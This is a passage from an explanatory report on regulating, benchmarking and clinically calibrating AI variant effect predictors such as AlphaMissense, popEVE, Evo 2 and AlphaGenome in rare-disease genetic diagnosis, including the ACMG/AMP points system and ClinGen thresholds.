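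A hospital laboratory then downloads the model and builds it into its exome test, and a director reviews and signs each report. Under the Texas ruling the test is a service, and the laboratory must validate it under CLIA, meet its accreditor's requirements and obtain New York's approval where required. Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA can regulate the model inside the test. Arnold & Porter think the agency could still treat the model as a device. The laboratory could respond with an argument Papagiannopoulos describes, that the FDA has no power over a professional service or the intangible tools within it. Arnold & Porter expect the FDA to enforce sparingly and focus on serious risks to public health, so the laboratory's immediate risk of enforcement is small. That risk would grow if the laboratory started supplying its pipeline to other hospitals.

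Next, a company buys the rights and sells a program that reads a patient's VCF file, applies the model and tells doctors which variants probably explain the illness. The FDA guidance treats this program as a device, however much explanation it shows on the screen. The company can seek FDA authorisation, or sell the program for research use only and keep its marketing consistent with that label. It might also try to become a laboratory by obtaining a CLIA certificate, receiving VCF files and issuing signed interpretations itself. It is unsettled whether this would work, because CMS has not decided whether such a facility needs a certificate, and the court did not say whether a test split between two organisations is still an LDT.

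In the last case, the hospital's laboratory has signed the boy's report, and a language model summarises it for his neurologist. The software reads a professional's finished conclusions, which are medical information, rather than the VCF file. The FDA's closest example is software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings and includes a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. The agency says it will not enforce the device rules against such software, but would if the software analysed the scan itself. By analogy, the neurologist's summary should escape regulation if the doctor can check it against the report.

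Software can easily lose that protection. The radiology example no longer applies if the software bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, and a language model that adds advice from its training data may do this. If the report calls a variant uncertain and the summary calls it "probably harmful", the software has made its own judgement about the variant's clinical relevance, and the maker can no longer say that the software only summarises. The FDA also counts software that makes recommendations to families as a device, so software that rewrites the summary for the boy's parents would be a device if it recommended anything. Software that only restates the summary in plain language has a better claim to be exempt, but its maker would be relying on a distinction that the guidance does not work out for genetic reports.

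## Testing accuracy on variants the model has not seen

To check a model's accuracy, a laboratory or researcher takes variants whose effects are already known, runs the model on them and counts how often it is right. It is hard to find variants whose effects are reliably known and that played no part in the model's training.

### Where the answers come from

Most tests use ClinVar's classifications as the correct answers. ClinVar gives each classification a star rating. One star can mean that a single laboratory submitted it, while two stars mean that several did and none disagreed. Few new variants have two stars. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, assembled 10,456 missense variants that databases newly listed as harmful or benign between November 2021 and April 2023, and only 47 of them had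 two stars or more. ClinVar's classifications also change as evidence comes in. For such reasons, *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, a study of inherited eye disease, presents its results as agreement with ClinVar rather than as accuracy.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested the predictors on harmful variants from the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), which collects them from research papers. Every predictor did worse on these than on the ClinVar variants. Some of HGMD's labels are probably wrong, but ClinVar's variants may also be easier to classify, so it is hard to tell which result better reflects the predictors' accuracy.

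Laboratory experiments do not rely on clinical opinion. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of one protein, each with a single amino acid changed, and measure how well each version works, often by how fast cells that depend on it grow. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, gathered such measurements for 207,460 changes in 36 human proteins. However, an experiment may measure a function that has little to do with the disease. These experiments also cover only a small fraction of genes, and they can miss harmful variants if the conditions do not resemble those in the relevant tissue, as *Structural distance to the tRNA-synthetase binding interface predicts pathogenicity* points out.

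To test a model on harmless variants, testers often use variants found in the general population and treat them as probably benign. The largest public collection, gnomAD, holds data from 730,947 exomes and 76,215 whole genomes. Livesey and Marsh prefer this approach to using ClinVar's list of benign variants, many of which are common and easy to recognise. The harder task for clinicians is telling a rare harmless variant from a rare harmful one. Using population data mislabels a few variants, because healthy people carry single copies of variants that cause disease only when a person has two copies. *Complementary Roles of Structure and Variant Effect Predictors in RyR1 Clinical Interpretation* excluded such recessive variants from its test for this reason.

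### What each metric leaves out

Sensitivity is the share of harmful variants that a model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless variants that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold the user sets. At a lower threshold, the model flags more harmful variants but also more harmless ones.

Most papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which combines the results at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But no laboratory uses every threshold. Rastogi and colleagues looked separately at the two ends of the curve, where the model either wrongly flags fewer than 5% of harmless variants or catches at least 95% of harmful ones. The predictor MISTIC did well when false alarms had to be rare and poorly when it had to catch nearly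 all harmful variants. It would therefore be a reasonable choice for confirming a suspicion but a bad one for a first search.

An AUC can also hide how many variants a model failed to score. The predictor EVE gave no score for 37% of the variants in the same test. Of the 26 predictors that the researchers examined most closely, 23 did better on the variants that all of them could score. This means the unscored variants tend to be harder, so the AUC of a model that skips them overstates its accuracy.

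The most serious omission is how rare harmful variants are. Suppose that a patient has 200 rare missense variants, of which one causes the illness. This is a realistic order of magnitude: Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, found averages of 90 to 161, depending on ancestry, in 4,780 genes chosen for their links to disease. Suppose also that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Then, on average:

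- true flags: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false flags: 199 × 0.05 = 9.95
- share of flags that are right: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.95) = 8.3%

That last figure is the positive predictive value, which depends on the mix of variants as well as on the model. In a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless variants, the same model would correctly flag 90 harmful variants and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be right.

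This model is useful for ranking variants. An analyst reads about 11 variants instead of 200, and the causal one is among them nine times out of ten. Symptoms and the parents' DNA can then help identify it, as they did for the boy with the *ATP1A3* variant. Using the model as a classifier would be dangerous, because about eleven of every twelve variants it flagged as harmful would be harmless. The unflagged variants need care too, because although about 99.95% of them are harmless, they include the causal variant in one family out of ten.

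The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that every patient has a causal missense variant. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues (2025), who introduced popEVE in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics*, studied 9,859 children with developmental disorders and expected 2,700 of them to have a causal missense variant that was new in the child. If the same proportion of patients in the example had one, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

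### How the answers leak into the model

Livesey and Marsh describe two forms of circularity, the inflation of measured accuracy that occurs when test data overlap with training data. In the simpler form, the same variants appear in both, which researchers can prevent by testing only on variants classified after a cut-off date for the training data. Rastogi and colleagues tested 60 predictors on variants that databases had classified after a cut-off in October 2021, and none of the predictors had trained on clinical labels released after that date. The team also removed any variant that shared a codon, the three letters that specify one amino acid, with a variant that had an older label.

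In the other form, the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants. If nearly every known variant in a gene is harmful, a model can score well by flagging everything in that gene. To measure how well this works, Rastogi and colleagues gave every variant in a gene the same score, the proportion of that gene's older variants that were labelled harmful. This had an AUC of 0.74 without using any information about the variant itself. They then built a subset of 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of harmful and benign variants in each gene. Many predictors trained on clinical labels did worse on this subset, while AlphaMissense and others not trained on them did no worse. Balancing can overcorrect, though, because some genes tolerate change less than others and a good model should use that.

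Population frequency causes a related problem. Laboratories classify common variants as benign by rule, so a model that takes frequency as an input can partly reproduce that rule. In this test, the best models that used frequency reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.88 for the best model without it. The version of the predictor BayesDel that uses frequency was better overall, but the version without it was better at separating the rarest benign variants from harmful ones, which is the task that matters in rare disease.

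Cut-off dates do not help when predictors have influenced the labels. Laboratories already weigh predictors' scores when they classify variants, and newer recommendations let some scores count for more. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants*, a study of a muscle gene, used AlphaMissense scores in this way. If a laboratory sends such a classification to ClinVar and someone later tests AlphaMissense on it, the model's agreement with its own earlier score counts as accuracy. Similar models benefit too. The newest labels protect best against overlap with training data, but they are also the most exposed to this problem. Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record the evidence behind every classification, so that testers can exclude labels that depended on a predictor.

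Until then, the cleanest tests use outcomes that no predictor has influenced. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* compares scores with people's measured traits. AlphaMissense ranked first in both large cohorts, UK Biobank and the more diverse All of Us. Livesey and Marsh used the laboratory data instead. They removed all variants found in ClinVar or gnomAD and compared predictors one protein at a time, which deals with both forms of circularity. They also compared predictors in pairs, using only variants that both had scored, so that a predictor could not rank higher by leaving hard cases unscored.

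They then ran 83 of the predictors on clinical labels without removing the variants used in training, which shows roughly how large the inflation can be. For models that had used no human variant data, standing on the clinical labels almost perfectly matched standing in the laboratory experiments (a correlation of 0.98). For models that had trained on clinical labels, the correlation fell to 0.84, and most of them did better on the clinical test than their laboratory results would suggest. SNPred and MetaRNN came first and second on the clinical labels but 13th and 18th in the laboratory comparison.

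AlphaMissense and popEVE fall between these groups because their developers adjusted them using data on which variants occur in living people. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* reports that missense variants AlphaMissense scored as only weakly harmful appeared in gnomAD 16% more often than expected. The excess was 5% for popEVE, and there was none for ESM-1v, a protein model without this adjustment. The two adjusted models probably partly learned which variants were in the population databases, so any test that uses population variants as its harmless set could somewhat overstate their accuracy.

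### Results for protein-coding variants

The table gives the main results from tests with some protection against these problems. It includes two sources not discussed earlier. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* introduces a rival predictor, FuncVEP, and compares new variants in affected children with those in unaffected controls. *Beyond the Black Box* covers one gene, *ACVRL1*, variants in which can cause a blood vessel disorder.

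| Test | Harmful / harmless variants | AlphaMissense | popEVE | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New database entries (Rastogi and colleagues) | 6,103 / 4,353 | AUC 0.88 | – | – |
| Experiments on 36 proteins (Livesey and Marsh) | No labels needed | 2nd of 97 | 4th of 97 | – |
| Developmental disorders (*Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*) | 3,400 / 113 | – | AUC 0.79 | – |
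| Neurodevelopmental disorders (same source) | 2,536 / 348 | AUC about 0.65 | AUC about 0.65 | – |
| *ACVRL1* (*Beyond the Black Box*) | 28 / 11 | AUC 0.935 | – | AUC 0.708 |

AlphaMissense is consistently among the best predictors, but several others scored within a few hundredths of it on the new database entries, and CPT-1 ranked above it in the laboratory comparison. Even when the best predictor was chosen for each protein, the correlation with the laboratory measurements averaged only 0.58.

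The figures of about 0.65 are well below 0.88, partly because the test counts every new missense variant in an affected child as harmful, although some did not cause the child's condition. The gap probably also reflects a real drop in accuracy, because these children's variants are much closer to what a laboratory sees in its patients than settled ClinVar entries are.

Orenbuch and colleagues report a far higher figure for popEVE, an average precision of 0.97 against 0.94 for AlphaMissense, when separating diagnosed children from unaffected controls. Average precision summarises the share of a model's flags that are correct as the user lowers the threshold for flagging. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the proportion of harmful variants in the test, which is also the score a model would get by ranking variants at random. In the developmental test in the table, 97% of the variants came from affected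 children, so random ranking would also give about 0.97. popEVE's score therefore means little without that percentage, and its lead over AlphaMissense on the same variants is better evidence of its accuracy.

A more useful test of popEVE measures how often it wrongly flags people. Orenbuch and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch half of the diagnosed children, then counted how many people in UK Biobank, who are mostly healthy adults, had a variant that met it. popEVE flagged 11% of them and AlphaMissense flagged 44%. popEVE's design should produce this kind of difference. AlphaMissense may be right that a variant damages a protein, but damage to some proteins causes mild illness late in life while damage to others kills in childhood, and popEVE's scores are meant to separate the two. The comparison comes from popEVE's developers and covers the severe disorders it was built for,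 so it does not show that popEVE would be better for an adult with a heart condition, for example.

In their best-known result, the researchers gave popEVE only the child's DNA, without the parents', and it ranked the new variant as the most harmful in 98% of cases. The test included only children whose new variant popEVE had already scored as severe, 513 in all, so a high rank was close to guaranteed. The 2,700 children expected to have a causal variant of this kind would have been a fairer test group.

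Evo 2 is weaker on this task. On *ACVRL1* it had an AUC of 0.797 across 309 variants, with an uncertainty range of 0.656 to 0.921, but only 13 of the variants were benign. It did worse than AlphaMissense and the older REVEL and CADD on the 39 variants in the table. One gene is too little evidence to judge the model, but the result is consistent with Evo 2's published tests on ClinVar, which *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* summarizes. In those tests, Evo 2 was competitive but not the best on single-letter changes in coding DNA. It beat other methods on insertions, deletions and other coding changes that AlphaMissense can't score, and scoring these is probably its best use in coding DNA for now.

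In *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families*, an Italian study, Evo 2 gave harmful variants significantly worse scores on average than uncertain ones. Eight uncertain variants scored about as badly as known harmful variants in the same genes, so the families' doctors can look into those. The difference in averages is weak evidence of accuracy, because the two groups' scores can still overlap too much to classify a single variant.

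### Why a good average can fail in one gene

A predictor's average accuracy may not apply to the gene in which a patient's variant lies. In *Understanding the heterogeneous performance of variant effect predictors across human protein-coding genes*, Fawzy and Marsh (2024) calculated AUCs separately for 963 genes and 35 predictors. Every predictor did much better on some genes than on others. The predictors also tended to do well or badly on the same genes, so checking a result with a second predictor is less of a safeguard than it seems. Results were generally better for genes involved in development, perhaps because evolution selects more strongly against severe childhood disorders and most predictors rely on evolutionary evidence. Predictors are also more accurate on variants that stop a protein from working than on variants that give it a new, harmful activity.

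Some of this variation comes from the test rather than the model, because the AUC rises when a gene's population variants happen to be mild and the harmful ones stand out. But models also fail on particular genes. In *GOLF*, a study of the glaucoma gene myocilin, AlphaMissense called 10 harmful variants benign in a set of 32, while EVE identified every harmful variant and misclassified one benign variant. A laboratory that tests mainly for glaucoma could not detect this problem from a genome-wide AUC. Setting thresholds gene by gene can help, and gave a net improvement in 96 of 101 genes in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*.

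Clinical cohorts show similar problems. *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants in the diagnostic setting* (Krenn, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on variants from 58 adults in Vienna with nerve and muscle diseases. Of 45 variants that the clinic had classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, AlphaMissense called 31 pathogenic (69%), 10 ambiguous and 4 benign. The original AlphaMissense paper had reported 90% accuracy on ClinVar. The four variants called benign are all well-established causes of disease. The researchers confirmed that the classifications would stand without any predictor's score, so the misses cannot be blamed on labels that relied on such scores. The four were roughly a hundred times more common in the population than the others, which may have made the model more likely to call them benign, since it takes frequency into account.

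The model also called 13 of the clinic's 21 uncertain variants pathogenic. These calls could be false alarms, or they could be correct but not yet supported by enough evidence. Krenn and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because their clinic reports an uncertain variant only when it already looks suspicious. Only following up these patients would show which explanation is right. The study's 66 variants are too few to give a reliable error rate for muscle disease, but the results suggest that a model's accuracy on ClinVar may not hold there.

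### Results for non-coding variants

Far fewer variants outside the protein-coding regions have well-established effects, so developers mostly test whether a model predicts the molecular changes that variants cause. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competitor in 25 of 26 variant tests, which covered splicing, gene activity and DNA accessibility.

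AlphaGenome's impressive record does not show how well it would work in diagnosis. On 17,675 variants that alter gene activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects when direction was included, but only 0.10 when only size was compared. The model is fairly good at predicting whether a variant turns a gene up or down, but poor at predicting by how much. For DNA accessibility, the correlations were higher, at 0.74 and 0.45. A diagnostic laboratory mostly needs to know the size of the effect, because many harmless variants shift a gene's activity slightly.

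One test, closer to clinical use, compared 338 variants linked to single-gene disorders with 3,042 matched controls, and 1,140 variants linked to complex traits with 10,260 controls. Stricter thresholds raised the proportion of flagged variants that were disease-linked, but missed more of the disease-linked variants. The test had only nine controls for each disease-linked variant, whereas a real genome has far more harmless variants for each one that causes disease. If a laboratory's filters left 10,000 rare non-coding variants, a specificity of 95% would mean 500 false flags, and even 99.9% would mean ten. To be as useful as a missense predictor, a non-coding model therefore needs far higher specificity, or strong evidence from symptoms and family members to narrow the search first.

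Splicing is the most practical area for now. AlphaGenome's splicing tests included ClinVar variants, some of them missense variants that AlphaMissense had rated likely benign. Such a variant can barely change the protein's chemistry and still cause disease by disrupting splicing, so using both models can catch harmful variants that one alone would miss. Predicting splicing changes that occur only in certain tissues remains difficult, according to the commentary *AlphaGenome*.

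There is less independent evidence. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* paired the model's predictions with laboratory experiments, but only for one blood-group gene. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2 captures the DNA folding that brings distant control regions into contact with genes. The model fell short, which the researchers attribute to its architecture. A poor Evo 2 score for a variant far from any gene is therefore weak evidence about whether the variant is harmful.

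### Do the models work equally well for everyone?

Studies appear to disagree about whether predictors work equally well across ancestries. Orenbuch and colleagues cite an independent analysis in which AlphaMissense and REVEL were biased towards people of European ancestry and popEVE showed little bias. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 tools on variants from 50 Southern African and 50 European men with advanced prostate cancer. Average sensitivity was 66% for the African men's variants and 71% for the European men's. Hoffing and colleagues, however, concluded that leading predictors perform about equally well across ancestries.

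Differences in how common the variants are explain much of the disagreement. Predictors are more accurate on very rare variants, and databases hold more of these from Europeans because they have sampled far more Europeans. When Hoffing and colleagues pooled all variants, nearly every comparison between Europeans and another group showed a significant difference. When they compared only variants of similar frequency, 5 of 42 comparisons showed one. This explanation is convincing, although frequencies are less certain for groups with few people in gnomAD.

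The prostate cancer result also depends on the labels used. The five-point gap appeared with labels from InterVar, a program that applies many of the ACMG/AMP rules automatically. With ClinVar labels, sensitivity was slightly higher for the African men, at 77% compared with 74% for the European men. Neither result is firm, because there were only 39 harmful ClinVar variants from the African men and 99 from the European men. This shortage may be the more important finding, since nobody can properly check a model for a population whose harmful variants are mostly unknown.

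Testers of DNA models usually insert a variant into the reference genome, but a patient's DNA also differs from the reference at many other places. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* reconstructed the sequences around clinical variants in 3,819 people from around the world. Virtually every sequence was unique over the long stretches that DNA models read. Protein sequences varied much less, but were most diverse in people of African ancestry. A score based on the reference may therefore be less accurate for some patients than for others, and an ordinary benchmark would not reveal this.

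Even a model that was equally accurate for every ancestry group would give some groups more false flags per patient, because they carry more rare variants. In the genes that Hoffing and colleagues studied, people of African ancestry had an average of 161 rare missense variants and people of European ancestry had 94. At the 95% specificity used in the earlier example, that means about eight false flags for one patient and five for the other. The number of variants that predictors could not classify as pathogenic or benign also differed, from about 22 per person in the Admixed American group to 35 in the African group. A laboratory checking a model for fairness should compare the number of flags and unclassified variants per patient in each group, as well as AUCs.

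## Converting a model's score into accepted clinical evidence

A laboratory with an accurate predictor still has to decide how much weight to give each score. If AlphaMissense scores a variant 0.93 out of 1, the analyst needs to know how strongly that supports classifying the variant as pathogenic, and whether another laboratory would give the score the same weight. The ACMG/AMP framework treats the prediction as one piece of evidence with a set weight, which the analyst combines with the other evidence about the variant.

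### The codes PP3 and BP4

Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, counts 28 criteria in the 2015 framework, each with its own code. The first letter shows whether the criterion is evidence that a variant is pathogenic (P) or benign (B). The next part shows the strength of that evidence: supporting (P), moderate (M), strong (S) or very strong (VS). PP3 covers computer predictions that a variant is harmful, and BP4 covers predictions that it is harmless.

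The 2015 rules limited both codes to supporting, the weakest level of evidence, and allowed them only when "multiple lines of computational evidence" agreed. Laboratories took this to mean running two or more predictors and discarding the evidence if they disagreed. This caution made sense at the time because developers had trained their predictors on proxies for disease, such as whether a change is rare in evolution, and had often designed them to find candidates for research.

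*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reports that requiring predictors to agree did not solve the problem. Many predictors share inputs, so agreement between two may add little to the evidence from one. The team also checked the developers' default cut-offs for SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, three older predictors that laboratories still often use. Among rare missense variants from the general population, SIFT flagged 50%, PolyPhen-2 29% and CADD 65%, although the team estimated that about 4% of the variants were pathogenic. No combination of the three reached even the supporting level of evidence. Scores close to CADD's cut-off of 20 were about six times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones, so laboratories using that cut-off were counting evidence that a variant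 was benign as evidence that it was pathogenic.

### How the evidence adds up

To say how much a score should count, one first needs a scale. In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the framework's rules for combining evidence nearly match a standard calculation in probability, Bayes' rule:

posterior = OP × p / (OP × p + 1 − p)

Here p is the prior probability, the chance that a variant is pathogenic before considering the evidence. OP, the odds of pathogenicity, is how many times more common the evidence is among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. The posterior is the probability after considering the evidence. A variant is classified as likely pathogenic if its posterior is at least 0.90, and as pathogenic if it is at least 0.99.

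Based on experience with clinical sequencing, Tavtigian's group set p, the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic, at 0.10. They found that the old rules fit if very strong evidence has odds of 350. The odds for each weaker level are the square root of the odds for the level above: 18.7 for strong, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting.

| Strength | Points | Odds (prior of 10%) | Posterior from this item alone |
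|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 0.19 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 0.32 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 0.68 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 0.97 |

Suppose that a variant has a strong score from a predictor and no other evidence:

18.7 × 0.10 / (18.7 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.87 / 2.77 ≈ 0.68

The variant is more likely pathogenic than not, but it stays in the uncertain class. Now suppose that the laboratory finds a second, independent item of moderate strength. The odds multiply, 18.7 × 4.33 ≈ 81, and the calculation becomes:

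81 × 0.10 / (81 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 8.1 / 9.0 ≈ 0.90

That is the threshold for likely pathogenic. Points give the same answer with less arithmetic. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.08, so points can simply be added, and 4 + 2 gives the required 6. Benign evidence subtracts points. Laner describes a variant that had been classified as likely pathogenic on two pathogenic codes plus BP4, the code for a benign prediction. The correct total was 2 points, below the 6 needed for likely pathogenic.

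The result is the probability that the variant is pathogenic, which does not by itself establish a patient's diagnosis. A person can carry one copy of a pathogenic variant for a recessive disease and be ill for another reason.

### How ClinGen calibrates a predictor

Calibration means working out what strength of evidence each score provides. The usual method comes from Pejaver's team and the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that refines the framework's rules.

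The team began with missense variants that ClinVar listed in December 2019 as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, likely benign or benign. They removed common variants, entries with no review details and entries on which laboratories disagreed. Where training lists were available, they also removed variants used to train the predictors. REVEL and BayesDel combine scores from other predictors, so the team did the same for variants used to train those predictors. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

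Next they estimated the prior as the share of rare gnomAD variants that resembled known pathogenic variants, using 363,894 variants in genes linked to disease. They could not use ClinVar for this because laboratories submit a disproportionate number of pathogenic variants. Their program repeatedly drew a known pathogenic variant and removed its closest match from the gnomAD set. The distance between the two stayed small while good matches remained and began to rise once they ran out. By then the program had removed 4.41% of the gnomAD variants, and the team took this share as the prior.

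A lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach the same posterior. With a prior of 4.41% instead of 10%, the odds required for the four levels of evidence rise to 2.41, 5.79, 33.5 and 1,124.

The third step gives each score its own probability of being pathogenic. The team took a narrow window of similar scores around each score, containing at least 100 ClinVar variants, and counted the pathogenic and benign ones. They then gave the benign variants extra weight to correct for ClinVar's surplus of pathogenic ones. If the whole set were half pathogenic and half benign, a window with 80 pathogenic and 20 benign variants would have odds of 80/20 = 4. With a prior of 4.41%, the posterior would be only about 16%, rather than the 80% the counts suggest, which is enough for supporting evidence. Strong evidence would take about 98 pathogenic variants in the 100.

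This "local" probability matters because an average over all scores above a cut-off is raised by the highest scores, so it overstates the evidence for a variant just above the cut-off. The team set each threshold at the lowest score for which that score and every higher one met the required odds. They tested the cautious end of the estimate's margin of error, which they calculated by resampling the data 10,000 times.

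Pejaver and colleagues then tested the thresholds on 9,114 variants that had entered ClinVar after the first set. Every predictor that had reached strong evidence of harm did so again. Four predictors reached that level and also gave moderate evidence of harmlessness: REVEL, BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4. The researchers recommend that a laboratory choose one such predictor before seeing any scores and use it throughout. A laboratory that checked all four and kept the highest score would be counting chance errors as evidence.

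### Newer models and single genes

*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY. All three could provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful, though sometimes for only a small number of variants. The table compares AlphaMissense with REVEL.

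| Points | Strength | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | Strong, pathogenic | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
| +3 | Between moderate and strong | 0.879–0.931 | 0.972–0.989 |
| +2 | Moderate, pathogenic | 0.773–0.878 | 0.906–0.971 |
| +1 | Supporting, pathogenic | 0.644–0.772 | 0.792–0.905 |
| 0 | No evidence | 0.291–0.643 | 0.170–0.791 |
| −1 | Supporting, benign | 0.184–0.290 | 0.100–0.169 |
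| −2 | Moderate, benign | 0.053–0.183 | 0.071–0.099 |
| −3 | Between moderate and strong | 0.017–0.052 | 0.070 or less |
| −4 | Strong, benign | 0.016 or less | Not reached |

The AlphaMissense score of 0.93 is therefore worth 2 points. The 2015 framework has no 3-point level, so the team added the 3-point rows for the coming revision.

AlphaMissense's developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" starting at a score of 0.564, which counts as no evidence in this table. The framework uses the same phrase only for a conclusion drawn from all the evidence, so a laboratory that copied the model's label into a report would be making a serious mistake.

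The newer models offered at best a modest gain over the four older ones. The team declined to recommend EVE because it left about half of the benign variants unscored and the genes it skipped had a different mix of harmful and benign variants. Neither ClinGen paper calibrated popEVE, Evo 2 or AlphaGenome. The method works for any numerical score and any type of variant, so a laboratory could calibrate these models itself if it had enough variants with known effects, but such variants are scarce in non-coding DNA.

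"Strong" can also mean different things in different papers. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrated its model, FuncVEP, with a prior of 10%, so a score needed odds of only 18.7 to count as strong, whereas ClinGen required 33.5. A laboratory comparing the two should check the prior first. ClinGen's higher threshold leaves a margin of safety. With a 10% prior, odds of 33.5 give a posterior of 0.79, while the points assigned to the score correspond to only 0.68.

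All these thresholds are averages over many genes, but predictors do much better in some genes than in others. ClinGen's expert panels can set their own thresholds for a gene, and one panel has done so for *RYR1* and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* extends this approach to many genes. To measure the effect, the researchers took variants that expert panels had already classified, replaced only the points for the computer prediction, and recalculated each variant's class.

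Most genes have too few variants to be calibrated individually. ClinGen's calibration set averages about six variants per gene, and the method needs a hundred in every window. Pooling similar protein regions from different genes helps, but it relies on the predictor behaving similarly in all of them. For most rare diseases, laboratories will have to use the genome-wide thresholds.

### Double counting

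Multiplying the odds is valid only if the items of evidence are independent among variants with the same true status. Among harmless variants, for example, those with a high score must be no more likely than the others to have a second item of evidence.

This fails, for example, with the code PM1, which gives moderate evidence to a variant in a mutational hot spot or an important part of the protein. Evolution tends to preserve such regions, and predictors rely heavily on evolutionary conservation, so a high score already reflects much of what PM1 measures. A strong PP3 plus PM1 gives 6 points, for an apparent probability of 0.90. If the variant's position adds no information beyond the score, the real probability is 0.68. If it adds a little, multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 4.33, the probability is 0.76. In both cases the variant belongs in the uncertain class, but 6 points would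 put it among those that prompt medical action.

Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit PP3 and PM1 to a combined 4 points. They identify the same kind of overlap with PS1 and PM5, the codes for a known pathogenic variant at the same amino acid, but set no limit there. A careful analyst would be somewhat suspicious of a strong score plus PM5, even though the rules allow the combination.

Population frequency is easier to separate. A laboratory can choose a predictor that doesn't use frequency directly, such as REVEL, and then count rarity as separate evidence. AlphaMissense is less clear because its developers used variants seen in the population as examples of harmless ones.

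Automated systems can repeat the mistake of double counting thousands of times. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a program for hearing-loss variants that adds up evidence with the Bayesian formula and a prior of 0.10. Besides PP3, the program has one rule based on its own protein model's estimate of harm and another based on the disease mechanism that the same model predicts. A single amino acid change can thus score points from several related predictions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the sum assumes independence, and they rely on a cap on computational evidence to limit the problem. The cap matters because the program placed 211 of 2,389 uncertain variants one supporting item short of likely pathogenic, so counting one point twice would change the class of any of them.

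An independent second piece of evidence usually comes from outside the protein sequence. For example, the finding that the boy's *ATP1A3* variant was de novo is independent of the predictors' scores because none of them used his parents' DNA.

### The revised standards are still a draft

ACMG, AMP, the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen have been rewriting the framework as version 4.0. ACMG (2025) described it as forthcoming at a March 2025 meeting, and the software company Zifo, in *ACMG V4 Draft preview*, expected its release by mid-2026, followed by a year's transition. But the schedule slipped, and the third pilot, planned for March, opened on July 14, 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). Developers were still changing the caps on splicing evidence nine days later. ClinGen labels the pilot calculator as not intended for clinical use, so laboratories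 should keep to the 2015 framework and ClinGen's published updates until the final standards appear.

ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, makes a points system the official method and groups evidence to address double counting. It puts functional experiments and predictions in one group and observations of people in another. Software adds up the points at each level and discards any above the limit. In the profile's example, observations of affected people add up to 5.5 points but count as 5.

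Other changes would give predictions more influence. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, one missense variant reached 8 points on predictive evidence alone, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic. That evidence must have included more than a predictor's score, because no missense predictor in ClinGen's calibrations adds more than 4 points toward a pathogenic classification. Known pathogenic variants at or near the same position probably supplied the rest. Even so, a variant could be classified as likely pathogenic without anyone having observed it in a patient's family or tested it in a laboratory.

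Benign classifications require much less evidence. A total of −1 point is enough for likely benign, so a single supporting prediction can decide the classification. When the pilot included such a variant, every classification followed the rules and came out as likely benign, but 42% of the curators disagreed with the result. Their unease is understandable, because with a prior of 10%, one supporting item leaves a 5% chance that the variant is pathogenic. The draft also relaxes the threshold for benign to −4 points, which corresponds to a probability of pathogenicity below 1%, whereas the 2018 model had assumed 0.1%.

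### What ACMG asks of laboratories reporting uncertain variants

Most variants with a high score but little other evidence will remain uncertain, so laboratories also need rules for reporting them. ACMG (2026) announced a new voluntary statement on this on July 1. Its main distinction is between people with and without symptoms.

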